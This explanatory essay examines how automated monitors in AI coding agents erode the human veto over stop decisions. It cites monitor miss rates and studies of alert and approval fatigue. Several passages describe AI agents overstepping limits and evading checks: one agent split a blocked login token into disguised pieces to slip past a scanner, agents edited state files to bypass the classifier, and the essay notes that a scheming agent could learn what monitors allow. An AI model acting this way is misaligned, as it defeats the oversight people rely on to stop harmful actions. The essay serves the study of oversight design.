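# How delegating stop decisions to automated monitors erodes the human veto

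## What a human veto over an automated system is

A human veto over an automated system is a person's power to stop the system from doing something it would otherwise do. A simple example is the stop button on a factory robot. The veto is more complicated for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer. An agent may take hundreds of actions in an afternoon, and organisations that run agents increasingly let a second automated system check those actions. People keep the right to step in, but the second system now partly determines which actions they see and how much they know about them.

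Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, recorded one case in its incident log. A developer told Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work within a software project, some stored on the developer's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The developer may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

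Claude Code can handle such a command in two ways. It can pause and ask the developer to approve or refuse it, or it can run in "auto mode", in which a classifier, an AI model that sorts actions into acceptable and dangerous, approves or blocks the command instead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier would block this command because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team subscriptions since August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

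The classifier is a monitor, an automated system that checks another system's actions and allows them, blocks them or refers them to a person. A stop decision is the decision whether to block an action or halt a system, and either the developer or the monitor can make it. Approving the delete command is as much a stop decision as refusing it, because both answers rest on the same evidence and determine whether the branches survive. Relaxing a monitor so that it blocks less also makes it allow more. People also make stop decisions when they write rules in advance. Claude Code lets the agent read files, and edit files inside the project, without consulting the classifier, so somebody at Anthropic made the stop decision for those actions once, on behalf of every user.

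A monitor that only blocks actions, and leaves people free to stop any others, purely adds to safety if people keep checking the allowed actions as closely as they did before. If they treat an action as cleared because the monitor didn't block it, they have handed over the whole decision.

### Formal, effective and independent vetoes

A formal veto is a person's recognised right to stop an action, whether or not anyone ever uses it. A job description can grant one, and so can a law. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, calls for overseers of high-risk systems to be able to override an output or halt the system with a stop button "or a similar procedure". (The same article also asks that they understand the system's limits and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, so the law reaches beyond the bare right.)

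A veto is effective if its holder sees the case in time, can judge it and can make the system stop. Someone with a disconnected stop button has only a formal veto. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call this a pseudo-option and give another example, a workplace that disregards the overseer's actions by default.

An independent veto is an effective veto that also catches dangerous actions the monitor has allowed. A railway is a good test of whether every effective veto does this.

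Imagine a supervisor with authority to stop any train on the line. Her stop button works, she knows the track, and she responds within seconds, but her screen shows only the trains the signals have already stopped.

Her formal veto covers every train, but it is effective only for the trains on her screen, which she can see, judge and hold. The signals have already stopped those trains, so she can change the outcome only by releasing one. When a signal wrongly lets a train through towards a washed-out bridge, nothing appears on her screen. An inspector who tested the button and read her past cases would find no fault with either. She can make the railway run more smoothly by releasing trains that were stopped for no good reason, or make it more dangerous by releasing the wrong one, but she cannot make it safer than the signals alone would.

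If a track worker telephones her about the bridge, her veto over that train becomes independent, because the warning did not pass through the signals. A screen that showed every train would also help, if she had time to look at it. Her authority, skill and button are the same, and only her information has changed. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a person "has an effective veto" in general, since she can have one over one train but not the next.

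### Levels of automation

Engineers have ranked such arrangements for decades. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were studying how people steer undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and they drew up a scale of how much the operator leaves to the computer. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave the scale the form that people now usually cite:

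| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
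| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it "decides" to |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person |

The permission prompt in the coding case is level 5, where an action waits until the developer approves it. Level 6, the one that mentions a veto by name, is a bigger change than it looks because the action goes ahead unless the developer objects, so a developer who has gone to lunch no longer stops anything. Auto mode is at about level 7 for a developer who watches the session, and closer to level 8 for one who leaves it running and looks up what happened afterwards.

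A single number can mislead, though, because a designer can automate different functions to different degrees. Parasuraman and his co-authors list four: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The railway supervisor has the final say over every train on her screen, which sounds like a low level of automation, but those trains are selected almost wholly automatically. A company that describes its agent as needing human approval for risky actions may be reporting level 5 for choosing an action, while leaving out something like level 9 for what the person is told.

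### Approving and supervising

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people watching a system's operation and output, and intervening when their professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. This differs from approving each action, where the action waits for a person's decision. Under oversight, the system keeps running unless the supervisor notices that something is wrong and intervenes.

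In Anthropic's products, users can mark each kind of action as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. Claude Code also has a Plan Mode, in which the developer approves a whole plan at the start and can intervene at any point while the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* justifies this approach on the grounds that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts and tend to most want to exercise judgement over the overall strategy. However, a plan can leave out details that a prompt for each action would show. For example, the line "remove stale branches" would not tell the developer which branches the agent was going to delete.

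People who use the agent a lot tend to move from approving each action to supervising. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites Anthropic's figures, which show that new users let the agent run on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Resilient Cyber interprets this as a deliberate change of strategy rather than recklessness. That may well be right, but turns vary in length, and the longest nearly doubled in three months to over 45 minutes. If experienced users give the agent longer turns, they could be interrupting more per turn but less per action.

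An interruption also comes after the agent has started, so it can prevent the remaining steps of a long job but cannot restore a branch the agent has already deleted. And it depends on someone paying attention, which is hard for a person who is only watching. The design guidance in *Automation* (2003), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, states that people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively, and need an active part in operating it to respond in an emergency.

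Both jobs happen in real time. Gaube and colleagues distinguish them from systemic oversight, in which people study a system's behaviour over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign it. An engineer who reads last week's logs and tightens the monitor's rules has no veto over today's delete command.

### What the person needs

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer must meet all of four conditions to do that.

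Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A developer who is prompted before a delete command runs has it, because the command waits for their answer. A developer who supervises has it only in part, because a deletion can finish before they can stop it. Sterz and colleagues note that a person who has only a split second to override an output may have no causal power.

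Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and how to avert it. For the delete command, the developer would need to know that the branches are on the shared server, whose work they contain and whether copies exist. A prompt that shows only the command and a name pattern gives little of this information. When the monitor allows the command in auto mode, the developer may not know there was anything to decide.

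Preselecting cases improves an overseer's epistemic access only to the cases left for review. Sterz and colleagues list preselection among the things that help epistemic access, giving the example of a hiring tool that sets aside the applicants whom the AI has obviously assessed fairly. This does help with the remaining applicants, because an overseer can study each of ten files but not each of a thousand. For the other 990, however, the overseer knows only that the tool detected no problem, so the reliability of those assessments depends on how often the tool misses one.

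Self-control, the third condition, is the capacity to choose a course of action and follow through. Drugs, lack of sleep and boredom can all take it away. The paper's example of boredom is overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. A developer who has already seen sixty harmless prompts that afternoon is in a similar position when the delete command comes up.

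The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. This can fail without malice, because the developer guarding against the agent's mistakes also wants the task finished. Sterz and colleagues describe the same conflict in a personnel manager who has to fill a post with the best candidates and also check the fairness of the software that ranks them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) links this condition to motivation. In four workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check how an AI had graded two exercises with 41 student answers each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. The workshops were small, but the reaction is easy to believe.

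*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), which draws on fieldwork on AI agents in a computational biology laboratory, also names four components, beginning with knowledge of what the system can and cannot do and sufficient observation of it. Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions on their own list together amount to moral responsibility. On that view, a developer who never learned of the delete command lacked the second condition and so was not responsible for letting it through, whatever formal rights they had. An organisation that keeps a human veto mainly so that someone is answerable may therefore fail to achieve that. Gaube and colleagues warn of an "illusion of human control" where people have the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do it.

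### Counting what gets through

A person can meet all four conditions for every action on the screen and still catch none of the monitor's mistakes. How many mistakes there are, and how many come into view, is a matter of counting. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 actions and the monitor sorts them like this:

| | Monitor blocks | Monitor allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 8 | 2 | 10 |
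| Harmless | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All actions | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all actions that are dangerous, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that a checker lets through: 2 in 10, or 20%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that it flags or blocks: 99 in 990, or 10%. (Anthropic uses the terms false-negative rate and false-positive rate for the last two, and notes that in practice lowering one tends to raise the other.)

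How much a monitor's warnings are worth reading depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. A person who reviews the 107 blocked actions finds a real danger about once in 13. If only one action in 1,000 were dangerous and the monitor's two error rates stayed the same, the reviewer would find a real danger less than once in 100.

Reach is the share of the actions allowed by the monitor that a person sees before they take effect. None of the figures above measures this. Someone who reviews only the 107 blocked actions has a reach of zero, like the railway supervisor, and both missed dangers go through even if that person's judgement is flawless. If the same person also reviews 100 of the 893 allowed actions, chosen at random, reach rises to about 11%. The chance that the sample contains at least one of the two missed dangers is then about 21%, and the person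 still has to recognise it. Reading the full log the next morning doesn't increase reach, because the actions have already taken effect.

In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the developer about actions after the monitor has blocked three in a row or twenty in a session. The developer's veto then reaches many more actions. But only blocks trigger this fallback, so it never happens in a session where the monitor wrongly allows every dangerous action.

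## How monitors come to make the decision to stop

Designers can give a monitor one of three roles. An adviser rates each action, but a person decides whether it goes ahead. A filter sends some actions to a person for a decision and allows the rest. A judge allows or blocks actions itself and involves a person only in exceptional cases. For the command to delete old branches, an adviser would add a warning to the developer's permission prompt. A filter would show the prompt only if the command looked dangerous, and a judge would block the command without asking anyone.

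People have already lost most of their control by the time a monitor goes from filtering what they review to deciding when to stop, as the figures for one of these products show.

### The path of an action in auto mode

In auto mode, "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf", according to Anthropic's launch announcement of March 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Auto mode for Claude Code*). In practice, fixed rules decide most actions and a classifier decides the rest.

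These include the built-in rules for reading files and editing the project, and the user's own rules, which list commands to always allow. Auto mode suspends the broadest of the user's rules. Someone who allows every command that starts Python, for example, has in effect allowed everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. Anthropic reasons that developers can review edits inside the project through version control, the software that records each change, but they can do so only after the agent has made the edit.

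Everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes to files outside the project. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to allow an action. It also removes the results of earlier actions, which may contain instructions that an attacker planted in a web page or file. In the branch case, the classifier would get "clean up old branches" and the delete command, but not the list of branches the agent had found. Anthropic accepts this limitation. When it tried including the explanations and results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions, which are steps toward the user's goal that the user would not have approved.

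The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the model gets the same material again with instructions to reason carefully, and its second decision is final.

Anthropic could have used only the quick check and asked the developer about each flagged action. The monitor would then have only selected which actions the developer reviewed. But on Anthropic employees' own work, the quick check flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, which would mean about 850 needless prompts for every 10,000 harmless actions. The reasoning stage reviews the flagged actions in the developer's place and reduces the number of harmless actions flagged from 850 to about 40.

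It is also in the position of the railway supervisor whose screen shows only the trains the signals have stopped. It can release a dangerous action, but it can never stop one that the quick check allowed. Anthropic's results from March 2026 show the price:

| | False alarms (10,000 real actions) | Misses (52 real overeager actions) | Misses (1,000 synthetic data leaks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
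| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Careful reasoning removed about 95% of the false alarms but roughly tripled the misses. That may well be a sensible trade for a product people use all day.

### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the refusal and an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. The agent therefore usually needs only one retry after a false alarm. Claude Code also notifies the user and lists the blocked action, which the user can approve for another attempt. The user cannot override some blocks within auto mode. For instance, Anthropic requires users who want to send secrets to an outside service to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

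Auto mode falls back to prompting the developer after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users cannot change either threshold. According to Anthropic's documentation, approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on, so the developer may get only one prompt before the classifier resumes.

Developers also run Claude Code with nobody there to answer a prompt. In March, Anthropic handled this by terminating the process after repeated blocks. According to the current documentation, the agent now keeps working after repeated blocks, though the blocked actions do not run.

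A user who wants to make a particular decision themselves can write an "ask" rule, which prompts them before any matching command runs, whatever the classifier concludes. A developer with such a rule for changes to the shared server would have seen the branch deletion before it ran. But the rule matches commands as written, so the same deletion inside a script could run without triggering it.

### How far to trust the 17%

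A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses. With so few cases, the true rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where someone or something had flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those are probably no easier for a classifier to catch.

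In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but was wrong about whether the user had consented. For instance, when a user said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes), the classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

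Anthropic presents the 17% as a large improvement for people who would otherwise switch off all checks, and "arguably a regression" for those who review every action carefully. It advises against using auto mode in place of careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. (How many people review carefully is another matter: in Anthropic's later study of 1,053 paid testers, the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than they did.)

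Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic's classifier missed 12% of these attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened the checks. Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate on ordinary work.

For an independent test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks with clear goals but unclear permitted targets or levels of risk. Of the actions that went beyond what the task allowed, 81% got through. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from the 17% figure to a different workload and do not regard the results as contradictory. That seems right, since they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks.

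The more lasting finding is about the rule that lets edits inside the project skip the classifier. Of the 253 actions that changed something, 36.8% were such edits. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent often got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. On tasks that involved cleaning up old build files, the miss rate was 92.9%. A better classifier would not have helped with the project edits, because they never reached it.

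### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, starts in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. The agent can act without asking inside the sandbox but must request permission to do anything outside it. Until April 2026, these requests went to the user, unless the user had switched off the restrictions altogether. Auto-review sends them to a second AI agent instead. OpenAI's product documentation, *Auto-review*, calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits stay the same.

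The reviewer gets more information than Anthropic's classifier does. It receives the results of the agent's earlier actions as well as the user's messages, and it can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. It does not receive the agent's hidden reasoning.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the design with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox permits 9,280 without review. The other 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. After four of the denials, the agent finds a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stops and asks the user.

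The user therefore decides 3 cases in 10,000, or 0.03% of all actions and 0.42% of those the reviewer checked. Under manual approval the user would have faced all 720 requests, 240 times as many. (OpenAI gives the reduction as roughly 200 times and notes that the ratios depend on the setting.)

No one is asked about the 713 approvals. The reviewer has already denied all three cases that reach the user, so the human veto covers none of the approvals unless the user happens to be watching the session. Nothing in the approval process would alert anyone to a mistaken approval.

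How often such mistakes occur depends on the reviewer's recall, the share of dangerous actions it catches. Trębacz and colleagues measured this on tests that included synthetic cases, because real traffic contains too few dangerous ones:

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Overeager actions | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Prompt injection (hidden instructions from an attacker) | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| MonitoringBench, hard version | 96.1% | 3.9% |

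Two of these figures slightly overstate how well the reviewer performs. The prompt-injection result covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When OpenAI included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%, although OpenAI judged most of the extra misses too minor to block. In MonitoringBench, the reviewer succeeds if it rejects any action in a whole run, which is easier than rejecting the one that does the damage.

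A comparison that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, a testing company, gives some idea of what the monitors add. The company ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no restrictions and 5.83% with auto-review, so the sandbox and reviewer together stopped over two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but Anthropic reports that only 0.09% did with the checks off, so auto mode's monitor had very little to catch. OpenAI has since released a new version of auto-review.

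The reviewer also checks a user's attempt to overrule a denial. The user can pick the denied action from a list and approve it for one retry, which goes back to the reviewer with a note of the approval. According to OpenAI's documentation, the reviewer can deny the action again if its policy puts that kind of action beyond the user's authority. In those cases the reviewer overrules the user's approval, though the user's power to stop actions is unaffected.

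Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated attackers at OpenAI misled the reviewer into approving commands. The company does not expect this class of system ever to offer firm guarantees. It also does not regard auto-review as a protection against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check its actions.

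### What the monitor is not told

Many of the misses in both products have little to do with the monitor's capability. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code, on the same 128 ambiguous tasks that Ji and colleagues used. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a series of experiments. According to the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files, but the request does not include that limit.

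Claude Code's monitor approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (54%), and Codex's approved 78 of 84 (93%). These rates don't show which product is better, because each monitor judged only the actions its own agent proposed.

Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which files the agent could touch and whose they were. On the same actions, the miss rate fell to 8% for Claude Code and to 20–26% for Codex, and false alarms also fell. Switching to stronger models had been much less useful. Codex's misses rose slightly, from 77 to 82. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to do the careful reasoning, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. The same switch raised the number of harmless actions Claude Code blocked in another test from 23 to 134.

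Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had looked up. In real work, the user is the person most likely to know such a rule, but these designs no longer ask the user. This is a good reason to keep people involved, though it assumes they would read the prompt and notice whose files were on the list. Stating the rule at the start may be better still. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks with an extra sentence stating the rule, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, and few users would write such complete ones.

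Even a clear rule does not settle every case. Codex's reviewer rates both how well the user has authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the rules spelled out, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised and medium-risk. It still approved 16 of them, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

A monitor may also be unable to tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. A separate file in the project determines what it deletes, so the same command removes only the build files in one project but the source code and its history in another. A developer reading a permission prompt would have the same difficulty.

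Wu and colleagues built a system that first runs each command in a disposable copy of the workspace, then gives the monitor a report of what changed. On tasks with harmful behaviour hidden inside ordinary tools, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with this system, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. One of the six was Anthropic's auto mode, but it used an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result is weak evidence about Anthropic's product. The method works for changes that the system can undo, which do not include sent emails.

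### Why a filter already makes most stop decisions

Suppose OpenAI had given its reviewer a different role and everything else in the illustration had stayed the same. The 720 requests would divide like this:

| Role of the monitor | Requests a person decides | Requests the monitor settles alone |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 720 | 0 |
| Filter | 7 | 713 |
| Judge, as in auto-review | 3 | 717 |

Changing a monitor from adviser to filter takes 713 decisions away from the person, and changing it from filter to judge takes four more. A company that keeps "a human in the loop" by sending every suspicious action to a person has still delegated 99% of the stop decisions, because letting an action through is also a stop decision.

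Most of the 713 approved requests may be trivial, such as fetching a web page, but the person keeps the decisions that matter only to the extent that the monitor can identify them. If all seven denials were correct and the monitor misses 9.7% of dangerous requests, as in OpenAI's test of overeager actions, the 713 approvals would include less than one dangerous request on average. At the 93% miss rate that Yang and colleagues measured, they would include about 93. Their tasks were ambiguous by design, so 93 dangerous approvals is an extreme case and not an estimate. But the person deciding the seven denied requests would see the same seven in either case, and could not work out from them how many dangerous requests the monitor had approved.

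OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents is closer to a filter. Tarre reported in March 2026, in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, that a model reads the agents' actions and internal reasoning after each session ends and sends suspicious cases to people. This monitoring differs from auto mode and auto-review in what the monitor can read and who receives the cases it flags. It also runs too late to stop anything in the session.

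By July OpenAI had added a monitor that can pause an agent's session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that tried to use a login token after a scanner had blocked it. The agent split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the whole token never passed through the scanner. The new monitor follows the entire sequence of actions because each step could look acceptable by itself.

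In August, OpenAI went further when training and testing its most capable models. Detectors inside the model run continuously and pass possible problems to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The model may still act during that time, but the rule resolves doubt in favour of stopping. However, the rule applies only after an alarm, so if the detectors find nothing, the activity continues without anyone having to show that it is safe.

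Researchers concerned about scheming have proposed trusted monitoring, in which a weaker but more trusted model checks a stronger one and refers suspicious actions to people. Auto mode and auto-review also use a separate checker, but their makers were mainly addressing other problems. Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeager behaviour and honest mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models make better reviewers, which is a reason to choose a strong checker over a weak one.

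The products also send a refusal first to the agent that proposed the action, with a reason and a chance to try something else. This helps an agent that has made an honest mistake, but a scheming agent could use the refusals to learn what the monitor lets through. Partly to discourage agents from gaming the reviewer, OpenAI interrupts Codex after three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews. Claude Code's unattended runs no longer have such a limit.

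## Why people stop checking: alert fatigue, approval fatigue and automation bias

Anthropic built auto mode partly because developers who see many permission prompts, most of them for harmless actions, stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue. Researchers have studied two related problems for longer. In alert fatigue, people who have received many warnings, most of them unimportant, become less likely to respond appropriately to new ones. Automation bias means following a machine's verdict, or assuming nothing is wrong because it raised no alarm, despite evidence to the contrary.

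Any of the three could cause the developer to lose those old branches. With approval fatigue, the developer has approved sixty harmless commands that afternoon and approves the deletion without reading it. With alert fatigue, the monitor shows a warning beside the command, but the developer dismisses it after seeing the same warning beside so many harmless commands. With automation bias, the monitor shows no warning and the developer takes that as clearance, even though the names of colleagues' branches are on the screen.

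Alert fatigue and automation bias are nearly opposite problems, since alert fatigue leads people to ignore correct warnings and automation bias leads them to trust a machine when it is wrong. Approval fatigue can set in whether or not people trust the machine. Both kinds of fatigue build up over time, whereas automation bias can affect a person's first decision. Because of these differences, a remedy for one problem can make another worse. Showing people fewer prompts should reduce approval fatigue, but if a monitor chooses which prompts to drop, there will be more cases where people see no prompt and may assume that nothing is wrong.

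### When ignoring an alarm makes sense

People also ignore alarms for the sound reason that most of them are false. Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor flags 90% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the harmless ones. Over 100,000 actions the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
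| All actions | 5,085 | 94,915 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real, or about 1.8%. Catching every dangerous action would raise that share only to just under 2%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise it to about 15%.

Whether such alarms are worth reading depends on what a check costs and what it could prevent. At two minutes per alarm, a developer spends nearly two hours for each danger found. That is a bargain if the danger is the loss of a colleague's month of work, and a waste if it is a file that anyone could restore in ten minutes. Someone who skips the alarms about restorable files is discounting them rationally, and a good night's sleep would not change their mind. (The organisation may see it differently, because the developer spends the two hours while the colleague loses the month.)

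Rational discounting and fatigue can look the same from outside. Two developers might each dismiss 95% of these alarms unread. The first has learned which kinds are always false and reads the remaining 254, which could include all 90 real dangers. The second reads one alarm in twenty, roughly at random, and sees four or five of the real dangers. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to know which alarms were real. To show that the second developer is fatigued and wasn't careless from the start, the researcher also has to know how that developer behaved earlier.

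### Drug alerts

Most of the research on alert fatigue comes from medicine. When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, software checks the order against the patient's other drugs, allergies and kidney function, and shows an alert if it finds a conflict. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, often by choosing a reason from a list.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts about potentially harmful drug combinations. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

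Many of those overrides were good decisions. Depending on the study, from 3.2% to over 90% of them were inappropriate. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020), an earlier review of 23 studies, found a similar spread, with graders considering between 0% and 95% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate. The spread probably arises because hospitals differ in which alerts they switch on and researchers differ in what they accept as a good reason for an override. Careless grading is a less likely explanation, since graders agreed closely with one another in the studies that reported agreement.

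The reasons doctors give for overriding alerts are not much help either. A common one is "will monitor", which a doctor might pick because they are about to order a blood test or because they just want to dismiss the alert. Few studies track what happens to patients. Of the 23 studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, five looked for harm, and all five reported that inappropriate overrides increased it.

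One of the 23, a study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues, shows how differently doctors can treat different alerts:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides that graders considered appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77.4% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% |
| Drug interaction | 60.2% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 28.6% | 82% |

The doctors overrode allergy alerts and kidney alerts about equally often, even though overriding was nearly always right for the allergy alerts and nearly always wrong for the kidney alerts. They overrode far fewer of the duplicate-drug alerts, so they weren't dismissing every alert.

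Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, argue that results like these suggest a cause other than fatigue. If doctors were just worn out, they would override every type of alert at a similar rate, and their worst mistakes would involve whichever type was most relevant. The doctors in Nanji's study may instead have underrated drug-interaction alerts, perhaps because the alerts were badly designed. Fatigue is a reason to show fewer and more specific alerts, but if doctors underrate a type of alert, the software should make its severity clearer, and showing fewer alerts could hide real dangers. The argument is good but not conclusive, since a tired doctor might still notice an alert that looks unusual.

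Researchers have mostly not tried to determine how much fatigue contributes to overrides. Ray and colleagues examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that stated how to identify alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts as a proxy. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. O'Sullivan and colleagues also found no consistent measure of alert fatigue. The 79.8% override rate therefore shows that clinicians reject most drug-interaction alerts, but not how often they do so because of fatigue.

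Ray and colleagues propose a stricter test for alert fatigue, which requires a significant and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes such as a busy season. By this standard, hospital doctors who ignored a useless alert from its first day do not have alert fatigue, because their responses never declined. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal still needs testing. It also assumes that fatigue takes time to develop.

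In interviews covered by *Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (2025), a review of nine studies, family doctors said they valued alerts but complained that there were too many, that some were inaccurate or irrelevant, and that constant interruptions could themselves endanger patients. Short appointments left no time to deal with every alert. Some doctors doubted themselves after ignoring one, and some found the system reassuring because it might catch something they had missed. This suggests that doctors can dismiss most alerts and still be reassured when none appears.

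### Permission prompts

Unlike a drug alert, a permission prompt usually gives no reason to stop, because it appears whenever the agent wants to take a certain kind of action, such as running a shell command. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the agent asks about all of them, the person should approve 999 of every 1,000 prompts. Even the poor alarms in the worked example are about 18 times as likely as these prompts to point to a real danger.

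*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and traces 105 of them partly to weak review by the user. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for instance because it named a setup script without showing the code inside. Users chose to make these reports, so the counts don't show how common either problem is.

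Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful as they got used to approval prompts. They clicked through familiar ones and sometimes skipped review entirely when short of time. The study warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust, because it may only reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving. A developer with a deadline may approve a prompt despite knowing that it deserves a closer look.

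Anthropic tried to measure this effect in a study published in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

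Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times out of 1,053 (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The classifier did equally well throughout a session, but testers refused about 17% of the time when the command came early and about 5% when they had already answered 50 or more prompts.

The fall from 17% to 5% is what approval fatigue would produce. But if all the testers had done as well as those who met the command early, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed more than 870. By this estimate, fatigue that built up during the session accounts for only about 4% of the misses. The testers may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their ordinary work, where Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. That would be a slower form of the same fatigue, but the study can't distinguish it from indifference.

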